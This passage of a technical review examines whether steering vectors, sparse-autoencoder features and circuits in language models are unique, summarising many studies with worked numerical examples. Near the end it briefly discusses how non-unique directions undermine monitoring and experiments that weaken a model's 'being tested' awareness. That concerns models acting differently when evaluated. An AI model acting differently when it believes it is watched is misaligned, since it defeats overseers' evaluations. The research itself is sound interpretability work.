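Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They made a difference-of-means vector for each trait, added a random vector perpendicular to it, and compared the texts the model wrote with the original and altered vectors. The effect size (the difference between the average trait scores divided by their standard deviation) was mostly below 0.2, which is negligible by convention.

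Two vectors that do nothing would also pass this test, and an earlier version of the paper, with three traits, gives reason to suspect that the vectors did little. In that version, the perpendicular vector alone produced between 95.6 and 101.5 percent of the original vector's result. There is no reason to expect a random vector to make a text formal or polite, so the texts would probably have scored about the same without steering. The formality scores also differed by up to 0.022, or less than 2.5 percent, which implies scores of around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and leaves little room for a vector to make the text more formal.

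The size of the added vectors also matters. They had length 1, but Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report the length of the original vectors. If an original vector had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would produce a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the original, and the two would be the same for most purposes.

A test on logits used perpendicular vectors $v_\perp$ as long as $v$. It compared two distances:

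$$R = \frac{\lVert o(h+v) - o(h+v+v_\perp)\rVert}{\lVert o(h+v) - o(h+v_{rand})\rVert}$$

where $v_{rand}$ is a separate random vector of the same length. In the earlier version, $R$ was between 0.49 and 0.90 for the six combinations of model and trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath take values below 1 as support for their theory. But the two activations in the numerator differ by a vector of length $\lVert v\rVert$, and the two in the denominator differ by one about $\sqrt2$ times as long. If all directions affected the logits equally, $R$ would be about 0.71. The six values average 0.70.

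In another comparison, random vectors of the same length as $v$ changed the logits by 54 to 105 percent as much as $v$ did, so later layers clearly responded to typical directions. The paper estimates that only 57 of 4,096 dimensions matter in Llama and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen, but it bases these numbers on how activations vary rather than on $J$. Later layers might respond strongly to a direction in which activations rarely vary.

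Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025) provide better evidence that different vectors can steer similarly, because they compared each steered answer with the unsteered one. They made CAA vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven prompt formats. Some formats included the answer, some an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some five worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. On average, the vectors from every format made the answer that shows the behaviour more likely, and no format was clearly best. Sampling chance can't explain the low similarities, because vectors from repeated large samples with the same format had similarities above 0.99.

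### Same effect, different mechanism

Even two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.07 may act on the model in the same way. Suppose both have length 1 and share a component $s$, while the rest of each vector is perpendicular to the other and has no effect. Then $\lVert s\rVert^2 = 0.07$, so the shared part is about 0.26 long and does all the work. This kind of ambiguity is harmless. One can remove the inactive part by projecting the vector onto the directions that affect the output:

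$$v^* = J^+ J v$$

where $J^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$. The result is the shortest vector with the same effect at small strengths. In the example, $(2,5,0)$ and $(2,0,0)$ both become $(2,0,0)$. In a real model, $J$ differs between prompts, so one would have to keep every direction that matters for any of the intended prompts.

Projection can't show whether there is one steering direction or many if the vectors work through different parts of the model. The vector $(2,0,0)$ raises the logit of A, while $(0,0,-2)$ lowers the logit of B. They are perpendicular, yet at $\alpha=1.5$ both give $P(A)=0.82$. Both change the logits, so projection has no inactive part to remove from either. They have the same effect only because the vocabulary has two tokens. If a third token had a fixed logit of 0.5, $P(A)$ would be 0.79 with the first vector and 0.45 with the second.

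Similarly, a vector for truthfulness and a vector for caution might both raise a model's score on a test of honesty, but their effects would differ on questions where the cautious answer is false. Braun and colleagues' results don't show which kind of ambiguity they found. To find out, one could steer with only the component the seven vectors share, then with only what is left of each vector, and compare the effects on later activations and on open-ended answers.

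### What would make a direction unique?

Venkatesh and Kurapath list extra assumptions that could single out one direction. The traits might vary independently, or the true vector might have only a few non-zero coordinates. One could also look for a direction that stays the same across settings with different accidental correlations, or that is consistent across several layers. Their paper does not test whether any of these works in practice.

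Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove a uniqueness result and build a method on it. Their sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in several concepts but not in all of them. Nobody has to label which concepts changed. If activations are linear in the concepts, the difference between a pair's activations is

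$$\delta^z = A\,\delta^c$$

where $\delta^c$ lists how much each concept changed and each column of $A$ is the direction of one concept. The autoencoder learns an encoder $r$ and a decoder $q$ by solving

$$\min_{r,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta^z - q(r(\delta^z))\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta^z)\rVert_0 \le \beta$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries. It therefore has to rebuild each difference from as few concept changes as possible.

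Suppose language and gender have perpendicular directions, and one pair of texts differs only in language, by 3 units. With the true directions, the autoencoder needs one non-zero number, 3. With both directions rotated by 45 degrees, it can rebuild the difference just as well but needs two numbers, each about 2.1 in size. The sparsity limit therefore favours the true directions. If language and gender both changed by varying amounts in every pair, either set of directions would need two numbers, and the limit would favour neither.

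The proof therefore requires that, for any two concepts, each changes in some pairs where the other stays fixed. It also requires that the changes cover all the concepts under study, that their sizes vary continuously, and that the concepts' directions are linearly independent, so there can't be more concepts than activation dimensions. Under these conditions, the learned directions match the true ones except for their order and scale. Scale doesn't matter for steering, since one can adjust $\alpha$.

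This result is compatible with the null-space argument. The autoencoder finds the direction in which activations move when a concept changes in the text. Another vector might have the same effect on the output, but it would not describe how the model encodes the concept.

Joshi and colleagues measured how well each method's features correlated with labelled concepts in Gemma 2 2B, where 1 would be a perfect match.

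| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that change language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies labelled by gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The method's advantage over the SAE is large for simple words with correlated concepts, the case it is meant to handle, but almost disappears on refusal. Real text may not meet the theory's conditions. The training also departs from the theory by limiting the total size of the concept changes instead of their number, and by using as many features as the activation has dimensions, because nobody knows the true number of concepts.

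Joshi and colleagues learned a vector for translating English into French from words for occupations, and it also worked on words for household objects. On those words, SAE vectors did no better than simple baselines. They measured how close the steered activation came to that of the French word, not what text the model wrote. They say steering was generally more accurate when the learned features matched the true concepts better. But when they gave the autoencoder more features than there were concepts, steering became more accurate even though the match became much worse.

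### Do SAEs find the same features twice?

Ordinary SAEs have no such uniqueness guarantee, and training them can produce many different solutions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets their initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

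Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 33,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M from different random seeds, shared only 42 percent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had clear meanings, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains a single SAE may therefore miss interpretable features that another seed would have found.

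Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that fail to reappear across training runs usually matter less. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature had a close match in the other runs, comparing only decoder directions. About 52 percent of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs), and about 10 percent were unstable (reappearing in at most 5 percent). Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features responded more often to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

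The unstable features of different runs also lay in similar subspaces. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial activations from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but each of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Different runs found roughly the same plane but split it into different directions. Steering along one of these directions could still work, but that would be no reason to call it the model's own. This explanation is less certain for GPT-2, because the subspace of unstable features there has an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the whole space, far larger than a plane.

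The type of SAE makes a large difference. The table compares SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer, each with roughly 60 active features per token. Accuracy here is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE type | Unstable features (%) | Stable features (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 0.3 | 81.0 | 83.3 |
| JumpReLU | 3.4 | 62.0 | 88.4 |
| Fixed number of active features (TopK) | 9.8 | 52.2 | 89.2 |

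The most stable type of SAE rebuilds activations least accurately. Stability alone doesn't show that features are right, because a method could make the same mistake in every run, but it is still a useful check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well.

With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens rebuilt activations nearly as well as the reference. But by a strict standard, only 2 percent of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million. More data also didn't consistently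 help on a test that uses SAE features to change one attribute while preserving others. According to their theory, more data will make the features converge only if the training objective has a single best set of features.

### Why one vector can have opposite effects

A vector's effect may also be inconsistent. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steering could work well on average but that its effect varied a lot between inputs. For several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt stopped the vector from working well. For some, accidental biases contributed substantially to the effect. For example, a vector that also contains a preference for the letter A will help steering on questions where A is the answer that shows the behaviour and hinder it where that answer is B.

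Braun and colleagues found that steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of their test questions. The share ranged from 3 percent for the most reliable behaviour to 50 percent for the least reliable. Reporting only the average effect hides these failures. For example, if steering raises the logit difference by 3 on two thirds of the questions and lowers it by 1.5 on the rest, the average is still a gain of 1.5.

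The failures were partly predictable from the examples used to make each vector. Each example gives a difference between the activations with and without the behaviour. Behaviours were easier to steer and had fewer reversed effects when these differences mostly pointed in the same direction as their average. Steering also worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour formed separate groups along the vector. Researchers can check both before steering, but the evidence comes from one model and multiple-choice questions.

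*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a thesis based on the same line of experiments, suggests that a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. The differences may also be scattered because many of the examples were poor, as Zhuang and colleagues found for a reasoning vector.

Even a vector that correctly represents a concept can have opposite effects on two prompts because the later layers may use the concept differently. To first order, steering changes the logit difference on prompt $x$ by $\alpha\, g_x\cdot v$, where $g_x$ is the gradient of that difference. In the worked example, $g_x=(1,0,-1)$, so each unit of strength adds 2 to the difference. On a prompt where $g_x=(-0.5,0,-1)$, the same vector would subtract 1.

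### When does uniqueness matter?

Someone who only wants politer text can use a vector without knowing whether others would work equally well, but they need to test it on the inputs they care about, including for side effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limit as one on what vectors represent, not on what they can do. Paulo and Belrose similarly suggest treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a list of the features the model uses.

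Whether a concept has one direction or many matters more when researchers use a vector for anything besides adding it to an activation. In the worked example, $(2,0,0)$ and $(2,5,0)$ are interchangeable when added, but not when used to read a concept from an activation or remove that concept. The table uses the unsteered activation $(0.5,-1,2)$, for which $P(A)$ is 0.18.

| | $(2,0,0)$ | $(2,5,0)$ |
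|---|---|---|
| $P(A)$ after adding the vector at strength 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Activation's projection onto the direction | 0.50 | −0.74 |
| $P(A)$ after removing the direction | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Measured along the first vector, the concept is present, and removing that direction makes A less likely. The activation lies on the opposite side along the second vector, and removing that direction makes A more likely. A developer who found $(2,5,0)$ by testing the effect of adding it could not rely on it to monitor the model.

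The same problem affects experiments that use steering to learn about a model, such as those that weaken a direction for "being tested". If the model then behaves worse, the change might have made it more careless without affecting its awareness of the test.

One correct direction is not enough for some safety proposals. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check that the model will never lie. An SAE cannot provide a complete list if it lacks interpretable features that another SAE, trained with a different random seed, finds.

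## Is there one circuit for a behaviour, or many?

A steering vector only has to change a behaviour, but a circuit is supposed to explain how the model produces it. If several circuits reproduce the same behaviour, finding one of them doesn't settle which one the model uses. Language models have too many possible circuits to check them all, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) began with networks small enough that they could list every candidate.

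### Every explanation of a tiny network

Their main example is a network that computes XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they searched it for explanations in two ways.

The first search started from circuits. The researchers ran every possible part of the network with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a cut-off that turns the neuron's values into zeros and ones.

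Often more than one cut-off works. Suppose a neuron has the value 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are. It computes OR with a cut-off of 0.5 and AND with a cut-off of 1.5. If other neurons in the layer already supply both OR and AND, the rest of the circuit is consistent with either reading. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

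The second search started from algorithms. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". For each step of an algorithm, Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons that could be carrying it out. They replaced those neurons' values with values from a run on another input and checked that the output changed as it would if the network were running that algorithm. They tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed, and both fitted perfectly. Together the two matched the network in 159 ways.

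As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2 percent did in the second. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't narrow the choice to one either.

These networks have far more capacity than XOR needs, which may exaggerate the problem. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although there was no clear further decline beyond four gates. A language model uses the same weights for very many tasks, so it may have fewer alternative explanations.

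### Turning Scar into Simba

Cammarata's essay for Goodfire, which argues that most neurons already have one main job, includes a demonstration on a riddle about *The Lion King*. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar", but with 18 neurons removed it answers "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. The 18 neurons clearly matter, but the demonstration doesn't show whether all of them are necessary or whether others could do the same.

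Yavuz studied these questions in three smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and set them to the values they have at the end of a simpler question, in this case "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Simba. This made the intermediate answer more likely than the right one in 28 of 32 cases, counting each model separately, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

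A group of 12 neurons has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough.

Yavuz then looked for minimal sets of neurons, which change the answer only when all their neurons are included. In 17 of the 28 cases, two minimal sets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Such pairs were much more common when the model was less confident, as measured by the logit of the right answer minus that of the intermediate one. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where this difference was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was 4 or more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results.

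Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 1. If the difference starts at 2.5, any three neurons change the answer, so the group contains four separate sets. If it starts at 6.5, changing the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. The effects in Yavuz's experiments did roughly add up this way, so separate sets may be parts of one total rather than separate mechanisms that can each produce the answer. Even when the 12 chosen neurons contain no separate sets, there may be some elsewhere in the model.

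Some of the effect also had nothing to do with Simba. Patching in values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85 to 92 percent of the right answer's lead. Values from the matching question removed 152 to 189 percent, enough to reverse it.

### A group that passes the usual checks

In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same neurons also reduced the lead on rephrased questions and on ten new ones. By the usual standards, these neurons looked like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

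But replacing their values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values every time, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Setting them to zero removed a constant that the model relies on, and there was no sign that it removed information about a particular city. Testing with values from other questions can reveal this, unlike a comparison with random neurons, and takes no more work.

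### Two circuits with few edges in common

Yavuz looked for alternatives within one group of neurons. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched the whole of GPT-2 small for alternative circuits. They found one circuit by learning which edges to keep, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing those edges.

On the indirect object task, this gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit produced the right name every time. The two shared 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the edges that appear in either circuit. On other standard tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5.1 to 11.0 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the same task and that they all work during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage.

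Their results also fit a less radical conclusion, that the searches may have found one small core with different edges around it. The overlap is twice the roughly 46 edges that two random circuits of these sizes would share. The circuits from 20 searches had only 11 edges in common, but random circuits would have had none, because the circuits contained on average less than 3 percent of the model's edges. Those 11 edges alone gave the right name more than 90 percent of the time.

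The two large circuits are also probably not independent. When Chen and colleagues removed the first and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing, even though 93 percent of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the few shared edges are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

Chen and colleagues argue that even the core isn't essential. They reduced it to a chain of three edges, from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to head 7 of layer 10, and from that head to the output. This chain alone was right 86.7 percent of the time. Deleting any one of its edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher. Deleting any two reduced accuracy to about 31 percent, which is hard to explain, since deleting one already breaks the chain. When the search could not use any of the three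 edges, it found no circuit above 80 percent for the whole task, but it did find good ones after they separated the sentences by the order of the names.

The chain probably works for a reason that doesn't explain the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues classified this head as a negative name mover, meaning that it makes the name it attends to less likely. In the chain, nothing directs the head's attention, so it should attend to all tokens equally. The wrong name occurs twice in the sentence and the right name once, so the head would reduce the wrong name's probability more. In the full model, the same head attends to the right name and makes that name less likely.

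Stricter requirements can narrow the range of circuits. Chen and colleagues used another search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 percent when circuits only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, and by 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

### Which differences can better methods remove?

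Researchers can get a different circuit just by repeating a search on slightly different data. In their study of circuit discovery as statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG overlap, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They divided the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits of 100 edges share 72, the overlap is 72/128, or about 0.56.

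| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Examples redrawn from the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks, subject–verb agreement, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others.

Some of the instability comes from estimating effects with gradients. When Méloux and colleagues patched each edge exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of its effect across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP, which uses gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. A better approximation could remove the extra noise, but not the variation that remains with exact patching. Méloux and colleagues also stress that unstable results don't prove that several equally good circuits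 exist, because too little data could also cause the instability.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the noise by correcting a flaw in EAP-IG. EAP-IG gives the gradients along the path between two prompts equal weight, although the activation may change slowly along one part of the path and quickly along another. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs at that point:

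$$S \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}\,\big(a^{(k+1)} - a^{(k)}\big)$$

where $a^{(k)}$ is the activation at point $k$ and $Y$ the output score. Take $Y=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-2)$, with $a$ rising from 1 to 4, so that the true effect is 2. Suppose $a$ reaches 2 only after 80 percent of the path. The gradient is 0 up to there and 1 afterwards, which averages 0.2, so EAP-IG estimates $0.2\times 3 = 0.6$. CEAP gives $0\times 1 + 1\times 2 = 2$. In tests on four models and three tasks, circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more.

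Circuits still differed between phrasings with CEAP. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. The results may differ partly because their paraphrasing test excluded this task and compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts. But Wu and colleagues also found different circuits for different templates on the two tasks that Méloux and colleagues did paraphrase.

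Training models with few non-zero weights didn't clearly help, because the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for different tasks. The models may simply have reused more of their edges across templates and tasks.

Wu and colleagues consider another kind of variation mostly harmless. A circuit that is faithful on average can score terribly on a single prompt, which tends to happen when the denominator of the faithfulness formula is close to zero. On one prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness rose from 0.27 to about 80 as they added edges to the circuit, but this increase is weak evidence about the circuit's quality.

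### One task, several procedures

Rai and colleagues compared versions of a task that differ more than paraphrases do, such as sentences with two names versus three, or active versus passive sentences. They made 136 comparisons across four tasks and three models. In 43 of these, the circuit for each version was also faithful on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits was faithful on the other version, and in 7 neither was.

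The drop could be large. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in a given box. A circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions in Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The share of edges two circuits had in common poorly predicted whether they would carry over. The median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits carried over, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

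A circuit can also score well when it combines separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and box questions in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuits found for each task separately failed on the other task. Of the combined circuit's edges, 98 percent were in at least one of the two separate circuits. A researcher who treated the dataset as one task would have had no reason to suspect that the circuit had two parts.

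Their remedy is to group the prompts by which edges matter for each one, then search for a circuit within each group. In the seven comparisons where neither circuit had carried over, grouping mostly separated the two versions, and in four of the seven the new circuits clearly matched different versions. In the other comparisons, it wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

Some of the variation between circuits reflects how the model works. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied addition in Gemma 2 2B for all 64 pairings of number lengths from one to eight digits. Sun ranked the model's edges by importance for each pairing, then grouped the pairings with similar rankings into roughly five groups. For example, sums with a longer first number fell into a different group from sums with a longer second number.

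The model's accuracy varied in the same way, tending to be higher when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. A model with one general procedure for addition wouldn't depend on the order like this. The evidence is a correlation, but someone searching for a single addition circuit would have missed the pattern. Sun also reports that chain-of-thought prompting can make a model's circuits more stable across versions of a task.

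### Does finding a behaviour show where to change it?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the approach of finding the part of a model that stores a fact and then editing that part. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had learned. To locate a fact, they added noise to the embeddings of its subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

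The experiments edited facts with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP block. One edit, for example, makes the model say that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. How much restoring a layer's activations helped recover a fact was a poor guide to how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and the effect of restoring activations explained only another 0.1 percentage points.

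The 94.7 percent figure probably reflects mainly the last layer, the only one tested where ROME's average success was below 96 percent. Edits rarely failed at the other layers, so there was little variation for location to explain. But this also means an edit can work at almost any layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override the information that several others add to the residual stream. Location helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which made the editing problem resemble the search itself. Even then, it explained only another 3 percent of the variation.

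Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the same question about edits to internal representations. They adapted methods for aligning language models to find the best edit at each location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located at the edited location, unless equally well-optimised edits elsewhere fail.

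The choice of unit also affects how precisely one can intervene. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks in five models, made of either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or single neurons. They built each task's circuit from the parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits for its individual prompts.

With EAP-IG, task circuits made of whole components covered a median of 88.6 percent of each prompt's own circuit, but removing a task's circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Task circuits made of neurons covered a median of only 3.9 percent of each prompt's circuit, but removing a task's circuit damaged that task far more than removing another task's circuit did. Someone who wants to disable one ability may have to choose between a circuit that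 other tasks also use and one that leaves out most of what individual prompts use.

The search method may partly explain this result, since EAP-IG was also the least selective method in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' comparison. When Li and Subramani used a second method, relevance patching, the gap in accuracy for whole components grew from 0.7 to 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

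An intervention can even have the opposite of its intended effect on a new prompt. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for encouraging plural verbs on one prompt, but patching it on another prompt made singular verbs more likely. They argue that nobody can test every phrasing of a task, so an intervention that works on the available examples may still fail in use.

### When are several explanations acceptable?

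Chen and colleagues attribute redundancy to the model rather than to a fault in the search. They argue mathematically that many edges each contribute a little to the output, so different sets of edges can reach nearly the same total. Suppose the right answer wins if the contributions add up to at least 8, and four edges contribute 5, 4, 4 and 3. The first and last edges are enough, and so are the middle two, although the pairs share no edges. The full model uses all four, so asking which pair is the real circuit is a mistake. The proof assumes that the model is approximately linear near the inputs being studied.

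If this is right, a small circuit still shows what is sufficient for the behaviour, but it leaves out part of what the model does. Describing the contributions of all four edges would be more accurate but harder to read. It would also distinguish this redundancy from Sun's addition example, where the model seems to use different procedures for different inputs.

One could also argue that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets us predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but make the same predictions. For those who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for the whole network, including the parts outside the circuit.

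Prediction and control are demanding standards too, because an explanation has to meet them on prompts that researchers didn't use to find it. The circuit for the first object in a list fails when the question is about the eighth. Yavuz's groups of neurons do better on rephrased versions of the same question, where their effects carried over with a correlation of about 0.98 across subsets, but they had little effect on other questions. They reliably change one answer, whether or not other neurons could do the same.

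Changing a behaviour takes only one intervention that works. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to guarantee that a model can no longer do something, because they have to block every route to the behaviour. For example, deleting one edge of the three-edge chain breaks a circuit that gives the right name 86.7 percent of the time, but the full model still answers almost perfectly.
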